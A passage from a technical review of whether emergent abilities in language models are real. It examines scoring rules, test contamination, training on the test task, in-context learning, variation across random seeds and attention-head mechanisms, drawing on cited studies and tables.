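| Writing short programs, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% quoted in the abstract is the best of the four results. The film task is the most relevant because researchers had often cited it as an example of emergence. The prediction for that task was 19% too high, which is still far better than having no idea when the ability would appear. However, the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and it still failed more than nine out of ten questions in every task. These experiments show that a model can improve steadily while its score appears to be zero, but not that anyone could have predicted a jump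 to real competence.

PassUntil also provides a way to test whether *p*^*L* accounts for a whole curve. If it does, then

log(−log(success rate)) = log(*L*·*k*) − *b*·log *N*

Plotting the left-hand side against log *N* should therefore give a straight line with slope −*b*. A longer answer shifts the line upwards but does not bend it. Hu and colleagues found roughly straight lines for programming, dates and films. They then tried eight BIG-bench tasks whose prompt examples follow patterns that models would rarely have seen in training. On five of these, the line bent downwards, which means success rates improved faster than the formula predicts, by a growing margin.

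They call this accelerated emergence, and prove that needing many steps can't be the cause. If the steps of a task improve at different speeds, the easy ones soon stop mattering and the hardest one limits the model, so the line bends the other way. That is a real problem for explaining every jump by *p*^*L*. But the evidence is thin, with 20 questions per task and no model above 2.4 billion parameters. On the remaining three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

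### Sudden scores and sudden usefulness

Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under a softer score, but thinks they can still matter. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and Wei argues that any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. An article in Quanta Magazine uses a similar example to make the case for partial credit. If the problem is 100 plus 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. Sanmi Koyejo, senior author of the mirage paper, says in the article that one can ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

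Both sides are partly right, because partial credit shows more about how a model is improving, while exact match shows more about whether anyone can rely on its answers. In the five-token example, a user gets a correct answer about one time in six when *p* = 0.7 and about three times in five when *p* = 0.9. Because the user needs the whole answer, that difference is real and not a product of the scoring rule.

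Barak makes this point about longer tasks in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. A single bad step can ruin a chain of reasoning, so many steps have to go right together. He adds that people often don't know how to break a real task into steps until someone has solved it, and without the steps they have no *p* to extrapolate. They might be able to predict a model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will be the first to solve.

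*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the length of task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it has an even chance of finishing a task six to seven steps long. At 99%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 69 steps. A gain of nine percentage points per step would look unremarkable on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models do not have a constant accuracy per step and sometimes correct their own mistakes. A later section describes simulated cyberattacks in which testers can count either steps completed or attacks finished, and the choice makes a similar difference.

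How suddenly an ability becomes useful also depends on whether the user can easily check the answers. A model that succeeds 0.24% of the time is useless to a person who has to trust its first reply. If a program can test each answer automatically, the same model needs about 410 attempts on average to produce a correct one, which may be practical. The model would then become useful to that user much earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds.

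Even when a jump is useful, researchers can work out roughly when a model will become reliable if they know *p*, its trend and the number of steps. But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. Wei said in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict exact-match results. Experiments by Hu and colleagues later that year began to provide such evidence, but it is limited.

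Abilities reported before and after GPT-3.5 have to be judged by the same scoring rule. Exact match and multiple-choice grading probably inflated the number of emergent abilities catalogued in 2022, and they can inflate reports about later models just as easily. A sceptic who dismisses a recent jump as an effect of scoring should also remove the old jumps that fail the same test. Otherwise, the apparent decline in new abilities will partly reflect a change in standards.

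### How to check a candidate

The right continuous score depends on the kind of answer. Researchers should choose it before they see the larger model's results, because with enough scores to pick from they could make almost any curve look smooth.

| Kind of task | Continuous score | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Probability given to the correct option, as a share of the total for all options | One divided by the number of options |
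| One fixed answer | Average loss per token on the correct answer, with the share of tokens right as a check | The same measures for a model that has not seen the question |
| Many acceptable answers that a program can check | Success rate from repeated attempts | Usually close to zero |
| A long task with known stages | Share of stages completed | The share completed by acting at random |

PassUntil suits the third row. It does not work for multiple choice, where a model that knows nothing will soon succeed by luck. Guessing can also be a problem with open answers, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles were common words. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends separating questions by difficulty, since an average can hide that a model has mastered the easy ones and made no progress on the rest.

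A test needs enough questions to detect the lowest success rate that matters. The number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is about 3 divided by that rate. A rate of 0.24% requires about 1,230 questions, and estimating it to within about a third requires about 4,100. On a four-option test, guessing alone produces a standard error of 4.3 percentage points with 100 questions, about one point with 2,000, and less than half a point with MMLU's 14,042. Repeated attempts can replace only some of these questions, because 1,000 attempts at one sum show little about performance on other sums.

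The test needs at least three models below the jump, because a straight line fits any two points. If the continuous score improves steadily across these models, and a curve fitted to their results predicts the larger model's exact-match score to within the measurement error, then the scoring rule explains the jump, which should not count as emergent. The jump passes the test if the continuous score stays at the level of guessing and then rises, or if the larger model's exact-match score exceeds the curve's prediction by more than the measurement error. If there are too few models or questions to tell these outcomes apart, the candidate is undecided, and neither side should count it as evidence.

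## Does the training data or the prompting explain the jump?

A jump that remains under every reasonable scoring rule can still have a cause other than scale. The newer model may have seen the test questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Its developers may have trained it on the same kind of task, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Or the testers may have failed to bring out an ability the older model already had. Researchers call bringing out such an ability elicitation, and they do it with a better prompt, tools or a little extra training.

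If contamination explains the score, the newer model may not have the ability. Task training can give a model a real ability, but then the ability came from the choice of data, and a bigger model trained on the old data might still have failed. If the older model failed only because the testers prompted it badly, the ability isn't new.

### Test questions in the training data

OpenAI reported that GPT-4, the first major release after GPT-3.5, achieved state-of-the-art results on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and said there was no contamination. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) recount in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that outsiders then found GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried. The newer problems could have been harder, and ten is a small sample, but a difference in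 difficulty would rarely produce such a clean split.

Developers usually check for contamination by searching for strings of text that match the test questions, which misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. They searched all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data for examples that pose the same problem in other words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems. They also reproduced the filters that several developers have described, including those for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none removed more than 6.5% of the reworded copies. About half of the puzzles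 in ZebraLogic, a logic test, were in the reinforcement-learning data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

To measure how much copies of test questions in training data raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a reasoning test with no copies in the data they had searched. They added reworded versions of half its questions to ordinary training examples, at about the rate they had estimated for MBPP, which is four copies of each question per 10,000 examples. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the questions than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model got worse during training. In an experiment with a higher concentration of copies, the gain reached 22 points.

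Gains of this size could lift a weak model visibly above chance, but they are much smaller than GPT-3's 72-point rise in three-digit addition. Larger models with more copies in their data might gain more. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as a debunking, because the scores reflect both real improvement and help from the copies.

### Training on the kind of task

The models in the MuSR experiment improved on questions they had never seen in any wording, so part of what they learned was how to answer that type of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this effect when no test questions are copied into the training data. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests to decide how to train a model, and they don't consider it cheating. For example,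 the developers of Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pre-training, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of pre-training text partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

Developers can automate the selection of training data that resembles a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple classifier to recognize the top 10%, and uses it to select text from the whole collection. A model trained on the selected text has been prepared for the benchmark even if its training data contains none of the test questions.

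Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fitted this equation to the scores:

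*A* = *α*·max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

- *A* is the model's accuracy and *C* is its pre-training compute.
- *r* is the score for guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- *c*ₑ is the point of emergence, the compute (on a logarithmic scale) at which scores begin to rise. Below it, the max term is zero and the equation predicts no gain from scale.
- *α* is how quickly scores rise with compute above that point.
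- *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- *ε* is whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested them all again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from the extra training, and some rose from chance to well above it.

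Memorized test questions could have produced the original gaps too. To check, they used two other benchmarks, ARC, which has school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Testers normally use a "cloze" format for both, in which the prompt doesn't list the possible answers. Instead, testers compute the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. In the multiple-choice format that MMLU uses, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to answer with a letter.

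| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format (points) | Gap in multiple-choice format (points) | Multiple-choice gap after fine-tuning all models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the three gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. If newer models had memorized the answers, they should have led in both formats. They led only when they had to pick a letter, which suggests that they were better at multiple-choice tests, not that they knew more. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar difference between formats within a single model's training. The model could complete sentences stating a set of facts after about 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions about them after 99,000, but it needed 868,000 to handle negated multiple-choice questions. Someone who tested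 it only with negated questions would have concluded that it learned the facts much later than it did.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap by fine-tuning some copies of the older models on task data and leaving others alone. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups, and the lead shrank to about half a point. In a separate test, they trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and GSM8K score. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 53% after they fine-tuned the older models, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

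### How far the adjustment can be trusted

The evidence for MMLU is convincing because a change of format alone removes the gap. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems might teach a model to do mathematics, in which case the older models lacked the ability until the experiment. The GSM8K estimate is also imprecise. In a related analysis by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the estimated lead after fine-tuning was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so they could have missed a real lead of up to about six points.

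The adjustment worked less well on some harder tests. Newer models kept a statistically significant lead of 2.4 points on MMLU Pro, down from 3.6, and of 1.3 points on the hardest problems in MATH, a competition-mathematics test, down from 1.6. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant. This supports their explanation that the fine-tuning questions didn't match the test closely enough, but it doesn't rule out a small real improvement.

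The result also doesn't mean that models stopped improving after GPT-3.5. *θ* compares models with equal compute, so it leaves out everything later models gained by using more. The models were all openly available, none had more than 70 billion parameters, and the newest dated from mid-2024. The result shows that better scores per unit of compute on these tests came largely from task training over that period, which doesn't rule out that the most capable models since then have learned something new.

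### Task training can create a jump or hide one

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then looked at how task training affects emergence. They fine-tuned the older models, paused at intervals to test them, and estimated the point of emergence each time.

| Task examples seen in fine-tuning | Point of emergence on MMLU (FLOP) | Point of emergence on GSM8K (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
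| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | not reported |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 320,000 | not reported | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, models needed about 23 times less compute to start improving on MMLU. For the Pythia models, the threshold moved from the version with 6.9 billion parameters to the one with 410 million. MMLU scores also followed a straight line more closely when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with the line accounting for 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. Using a continuous metric, the Brier score, had not removed the jump on MMLU. The cloze format made the rise smoother without any fine-tuning.

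Du and colleagues saw steady improvement on a reading test with a similar format, so multiple choice may lower a model's performance mainly on questions that are already difficult for it, though nobody has tested that directly.

Given these numbers, a jump can appear between releases without any increase in scale. Suppose a company trains two models with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each, and adds 64,000 multiple-choice questions to the second one's training. The first model scores at chance on MMLU because it is below the threshold of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The added questions lower the threshold to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the second model scores above chance. The second model does have a new ability, but it comes from the added questions rather than from scale.

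Training on task data can also make emergence seem to have stopped. The smallest of the newer models in the study used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is above the lowest threshold in the table for either test. If a developer gives every model in a family enough task training, even the smallest will beat chance, and the graph will show a steady climb with no flat stretch before it. Without the task data, the same family's scores would have jumped. The practice seems to have spread in late 2023, so it could have removed jumps from the results during the period in dispute. This is an inference from the fine-tuning experiments, and nobody has counted how many jumps disappeared this way.

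*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows both effects in a small experiment. Researchers mixed examples of an artificial task, completing sentences that contain names, into the pre-training data at different rates. Models trained without any examples never learned the task. When examples made up 5% or 15% of the data, accuracy first dipped below chance and then recovered. At 30%, accuracy was already above chance at the first check after training began, so no turning point was visible. These models were also worse at applying the rule to unfamiliar names.

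*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models from several families acquire abilities in similar orders. It recorded when each model reached 80% accuracy on a range of simple tasks, and the orders had rank correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. If the developers' choice of data were the whole explanation, the orders should differ more than this between companies. But the similarity held only when emergence meant reaching a fixed score such as 80%. The similarity is also compatible with a large effect of task training, which could bring many abilities forward without changing their order.

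### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3's results in the 2022 catalogue came from few-shot prompts. A good score therefore required both the ability to do the task and the ability to learn it from the prompt's worked examples, called in-context learning. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two abilities.

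"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" reports more than 1,000 experiments on 20 models from four families, with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters. Of the 22 tasks, 14 were BIG-bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent in GPT-3, seven were BIG-bench tasks that had not been called emergent, and the last was GSM8K. The researchers tested models with five worked examples in the prompt and with none. They suspected that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning indirectly, by treating an instruction as if it were a set of examples, so their main test used GPT models without instruction tuning and gave them no examples.

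Under those conditions, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on four of the 14 supposedly emergent tasks. It beat chance on seven others, but this was predictable from the smaller models' scores. On two more, one about common misconceptions and one with questions needing several steps, it beat chance unexpectedly but by less than five points. The only clear case of emergence among the 14 was a test of knowledge about Hindu mythology. The other clear case among all 22 tasks was a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which nobody had listed as emergent. Lu and colleagues point out that the mythology test needs only recall and the nonsense-word test only a grasp of grammar, and conclude that no reasoning ability had emerged.

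The researchers reproduced the earlier findings of emergence when they used instruction-tuned models and put five examples in the prompt, so their scoring method could detect it. They also rewrote prompts to suit models without instruction tuning and read 50 outputs per task by hand. These checks make it less likely that GPT-3 failed only because the prompts didn't make the task clear, but they don't rule it out, because examples are the usual way to show a base model what the task is.

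For the half of the tasks that GPT-3 could do without examples, the argument depends on whether the smaller models' results made its performance predictable. But there were only three smaller models, and GPT-3 was 26 times as big as the largest of them, so this evidence has the same weakness as the GPT-3 experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues.

A more basic objection is that in-context learning is itself an ability. Wei and colleagues define emergence by whether an ability was present and predictable, and they don't require the model to manage without examples. Lu and colleagues reply that in-context learning improves predictably with scale, because the improvement is gradual. Even if they are right, knowing that a bigger model will learn better from examples isn't enough to predict which tasks it will be able to learn. Later work described by Berti and colleagues supports a close link between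 in-context learning and emergent abilities. When researchers continued a model's pre-training on text without any English, it lost nearly all its in-context learning within 2,000 steps, well before its scores on ordinary tests fell. Mixing in English preserved more than 94% of its in-context learning.

To test their idea about instruction tuning, Lu and colleagues compared two models. GPT-J had no instruction tuning but received examples, while the much smaller Flan-T5-large had instruction tuning but received no examples. They beat chance on largely the same tasks, with five clear exceptions out of 21. This overlap gives the idea some support, but two models can succeed at the same tasks by different methods, and beating chance doesn't require much ability.

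Lu and colleagues assumed that no test questions had leaked into training beyond what developers had reported, and they tested only in English. The newest OpenAI model they tested was text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 generation, and the newer models in their study, from the LLaMA and Falcon families, had at most 40 billion parameters. They extend their conclusion to GPT-4 and to any model of any size that hallucinates or needs careful prompting, but they did not test GPT-4 or anything stronger. Their standard, which doesn't count success with examples in the prompt, also doesn't support the claim that emergence stopped with GPT-3.5, because by that standard almost nothing on the 2022 list had emerged in the first place.

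### How much help an older model should get

To decide whether an ability is new, testers should give the older model a fair chance to show it, but it's less clear how much help is fair. A better prompt leaves the model unchanged, so any ability it brings out was already there. Fine-tuning changes the model and might teach it the ability. It is more likely to be bringing out an existing ability when testers use less task material and that material has less in common with the test.

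Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use only one labelled example. Their method first rewards the model for solving that example, then trains it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each response that agrees with the model's most common answer. They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model for mathematics and to versions of it that others had fine-tuned for reasoning. Before this training, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average, and almost all of that lead disappeared afterwards. A single example can hardly have taught the base model mathematics, so it must already have had most of the ability.

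One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so the method doesn't simply make all models look alike. Training on the test questions could have inflated the scores even without the answers, but when Wang and Heckel held back half the questions, the models did about equally well on both halves. They also found a weakness in the approach that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. Fine-tuning one base model on 1,000 examples changed its score on a mathematics test by more than 16%, depending on which collection the examples came from. Their result is evidence about these models, and a later section covers the wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning abilities.

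### What outsiders can check

How much of this anyone can verify depends on what the developer has released.

| Question | Training data released | Only the model's weights released | Access only through the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the test questions in the training data? | Search for exact and reworded copies | Look for indirect signs | Look for indirect signs or rely on the company's figures |
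| Did the developer train on the kind of task? | Inspect the data | Change the format, or fine-tune all models on the same examples | Change the format |
| Could the older model do it with more help? | Try better prompts and fine-tuning | Try better prompts and fine-tuning | Try better prompts, and fine-tuning if the company allows it |

Even with full access to the training data, searching it for duplicates is slow and incomplete. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors just to prepare their sample of Olmo 3's data. The automatic judge they used missed 30% of one kind of duplicate for Codeforces, so their percentages are lower limits.

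Outsiders can't search most models' training data for test questions. Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found that only nine came with enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis of the overlap. GPT-4 was one of those five, and the Codeforces episode shows that such an analysis can miss a problem. Without the data, outsiders can look for signs in a model's behavior, such as continuing a test question word for word or giving the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. These methods have limited reliability, and a developer could train a model not to show such signs.

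For closed models, new questions are a better safeguard against contamination. Testers can write them after the model's training data was collected, or keep them private. Neither precaution prevents task training, because developers can still train a model on other multiple-choice questions. Access to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was restricted to prevent contamination, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models led by 1.4 points until all the models received the same task training. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second test from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If the score rises on the first test but not the second, this suggests that the model has improved at the test more than at the subject.

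When a claim compares GPT-3.5 with a newer model, GPT-3.5's abilities are the hardest part to check. OpenAI has not released GPT-3.5's weights or training data, so outsiders can fine-tune it only through the company, and only while the company offers it. Published scores from 2022 and 2023 reflect the prompts used at the time, so a tester who treats them as GPT-3.5's limit will sometimes mistake better prompting for a new ability.

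## Would the jump recur if the model were trained again?

Even a perfect test of GPT-3.5 would show only what one training run produced. A random seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. Training again with the same data, design and compute but a different seed gives a different model, which may not have the same abilities.

Scaling graphs usually show one training run per model size because training is expensive. *ReScraper* (2026), a web-text cleaning project, repeated training with five seeds only for its smallest model (400 million parameters) and describes this as common practice. If results vary a lot between runs, a jump on a graph with one run per size could move to a different size or disappear when the models are trained again.

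### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this variation by training small models of each size from 250 seeds on a counting task and 200 on an addition task. In the counting task, a model given 5 and 9 had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it had to write the digits of the answer in reverse order. The counting models trained on lengths of up to 30 and were tested at 60, while the addition models trained on lengths of up to 35 and were tested at 40. A model could therefore pass only if it had learned a procedure that worked at lengths greater than those it had trained on.

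At the smallest sizes, every run failed the addition test. At many of the larger sizes, the runs formed two groups, one with high accuracy and one with accuracy near zero. Plotting one run at each size could therefore produce a nearly straight line or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. Zhao and colleagues found examples of both by ranking their seeds with the BIG-bench emergence score and a similar score for straightness.

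The average over all seeds rose fairly gradually on the addition task, while the most common result jumped. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy also rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly became possible. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. There was therefore a real threshold in scale, but most runs just above it still failed, so a graph with one run per size would usually put the threshold too high.

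On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models got wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Changes in the chance that a run succeeds could also explain some of Wei's examples of abilities that get worse before they improve.

Exact-match scoring might also have split the results into two groups, as Schaeffer and colleagues would suspect. To check, Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer across the test. The runs still formed two groups on this measure, which is a continuous counterpart to exact match.

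### An example with five sizes

Suppose the chance that a training run acquires some ability rises steadily from 10% to 90% across five model sizes. A run that acquires the ability gets 80% accuracy, and any other run gets zero. The last three columns of the table show what three teams might find if each trained one model per size.

| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Team A | Team B | Team C |
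|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average score rises by 16 points at every step, but no team can see this because each run scores either 0% or 80%. If the runs are independent, 57% of teams will find a single jump with no later drop. Another 41% will see accuracy fall from 80% to zero at least once, as Team C did, and 2% will get the same result at every size. Teams A and B used the same method and made no mistakes, but if each size uses ten times as much compute as the one before, they will report thresholds that differ by a factor of 100 in compute.

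Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because a small model's starting weights would still have no meaningful relation to a large one's. A few extra runs help only a little. With ten runs per size, the standard error of the average at the middle size is about 13 points, almost as large as the increase from that size to the next. With 100 runs, it falls to 4 points.

### Language models and grammar

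Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. For each mixture, they trained up to 80 copies, each with different random weights in those layers.

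When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies stayed near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model needed fewer questions, and at 10% all its copies scored 25% or more.

The groups remained when the researchers measured loss. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a single-peaked distribution, to the smaller model's losses at 10%. The *p*-value was below 0.001, so results drawn from a single-peaked distribution would depart this far less than once in a thousand tries. The copies' losses on their training data formed a single smooth peak, so the split was specific to the tested task.

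The 80 copies make this experiment seem like stronger evidence about emergence than it is. A score near zero is far worse than guessing, so a model with that score can't be giving valid answers. The two groups therefore differ mostly in whether they learned the multiple-choice format. The copies also shared nearly all of their pre-training, so the results don't show how much separately trained models would differ in knowledge or reasoning.

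Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first one, but the rules gave different answers on the test sentences. The correct rule, moving the main auxiliary, turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the other turns it into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

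Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. With more layers, each model followed one rule more consistently, but results varied more between runs. Average accuracy across seeds could still jump, rising from near zero to about 80% when the researchers raised the share of training sentences that favoured the correct rule to 10%.

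### What changes inside the model

A model can also acquire an ability suddenly during a single training run, and researchers have traced some of these changes to parts of the network called attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and passes on information from each in proportion to its weight. The weights are called the head's attention pattern. Early in training, heads often spread their weight fairly evenly, but many tasks require a head to put most of it on a few tokens.

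*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of attention heads that work together to continue repeated text. A head in one layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find where the current token appeared before, and makes the token that followed it there more likely to come next. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model that has seen "Dursleys" can predict "leys" when it next reaches "Durs". The same mechanism makes the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

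Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same period. The measure is a difference in loss, so the scoring rule can't explain the change.

One-layer models cannot link heads in this way, and they improved little until the researchers modified their design to make induction possible. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later confirmed in a minimal model that the fall in loss coincided with the formation of an induction head. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence that induction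 heads account for most in-context learning.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar change in BERT. Its attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, and soon after, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This happened at about the same point in training in runs with three different seeds, and the change also appeared under continuous scores. When the researchers penalized this kind of attention throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities never appeared.

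### Abilities that arrive at random times

Other abilities have a much less regular onset. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They tested copies saved at intervals during training on four simple tasks:

- repeating a string of numbers;
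- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text;
- continuing a numbered list;
- choosing the right one of two names to finish a sentence.

Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten models did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Copies were saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step run, so the rise took less than 1% of training. A change does look more sudden in probability than in loss, though, because a loss of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7% and a loss of 1 to 37%.

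To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the copies of the model saved just before and just after an ability appeared. They then replaced attention patterns in the earlier copy with those from the later one, without changing the earlier copy's weights. Doing this for 16 attention heads closed most of the gap between the two copies in the probability of the correct answer. The earlier copy could already do the rest of the computation, but it was attending to the wrong tokens.

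This is good evidence of a mechanism, though the ability appears only one saved copy earlier. The researchers also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt. They got more direct evidence about how models learn by using artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one task, each bit of the answer depended on eight of 16 earlier bits, and a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

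They also showed that the same rule can be learned gradually or suddenly. The model had to predict rows of cells, where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With short rows the loss fell smoothly, and with longer rows it stayed flat and then dropped. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. The rule was no more complicated, but the relevant cells were harder to find in a longer row.

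An abrupt change during training doesn't necessarily produce a jump between model sizes. For example, induction heads form early in all models with more than one layer, and Olsson and colleagues measured about the same gain from them in small and large models. A jump between sizes can appear if some models finish training before they learn the ability. Larger models learn it earlier on average, so more of them have it by the end of training. This would explain why the share of successful runs rises with size, and why the jump can appear at almost any size when only one model is trained at each.

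Baherwani and colleagues mostly used one prompt per task because models learned to answer different prompts for the same task at different times. The score on a whole test would therefore rise more gradually than the score on a single prompt. Similarly, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) reports many small breakthroughs that an overall loss curve can hide.

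These experiments show that models acquire some abilities abruptly, through changes that researchers can identify and manipulate, but they don't show that the abilities in the 2022 catalogue appeared this way. GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study, and repeating a string is far simpler than solving a word problem. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

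### Do larger models depend less on luck?

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On all 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs was about two percentage points or less. Training may have stopped too early for some models to jump and others not, so the small spread may not show that luck matters little at this size. The models had read 210 billion tokens and were still at chance on MMLU in its usual format. Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same mixture, and it jumped at around 800 billion tokens under both accuracy and a continuous score. They trained only one such model, so nobody knows whether a second would have jumped at the same point.

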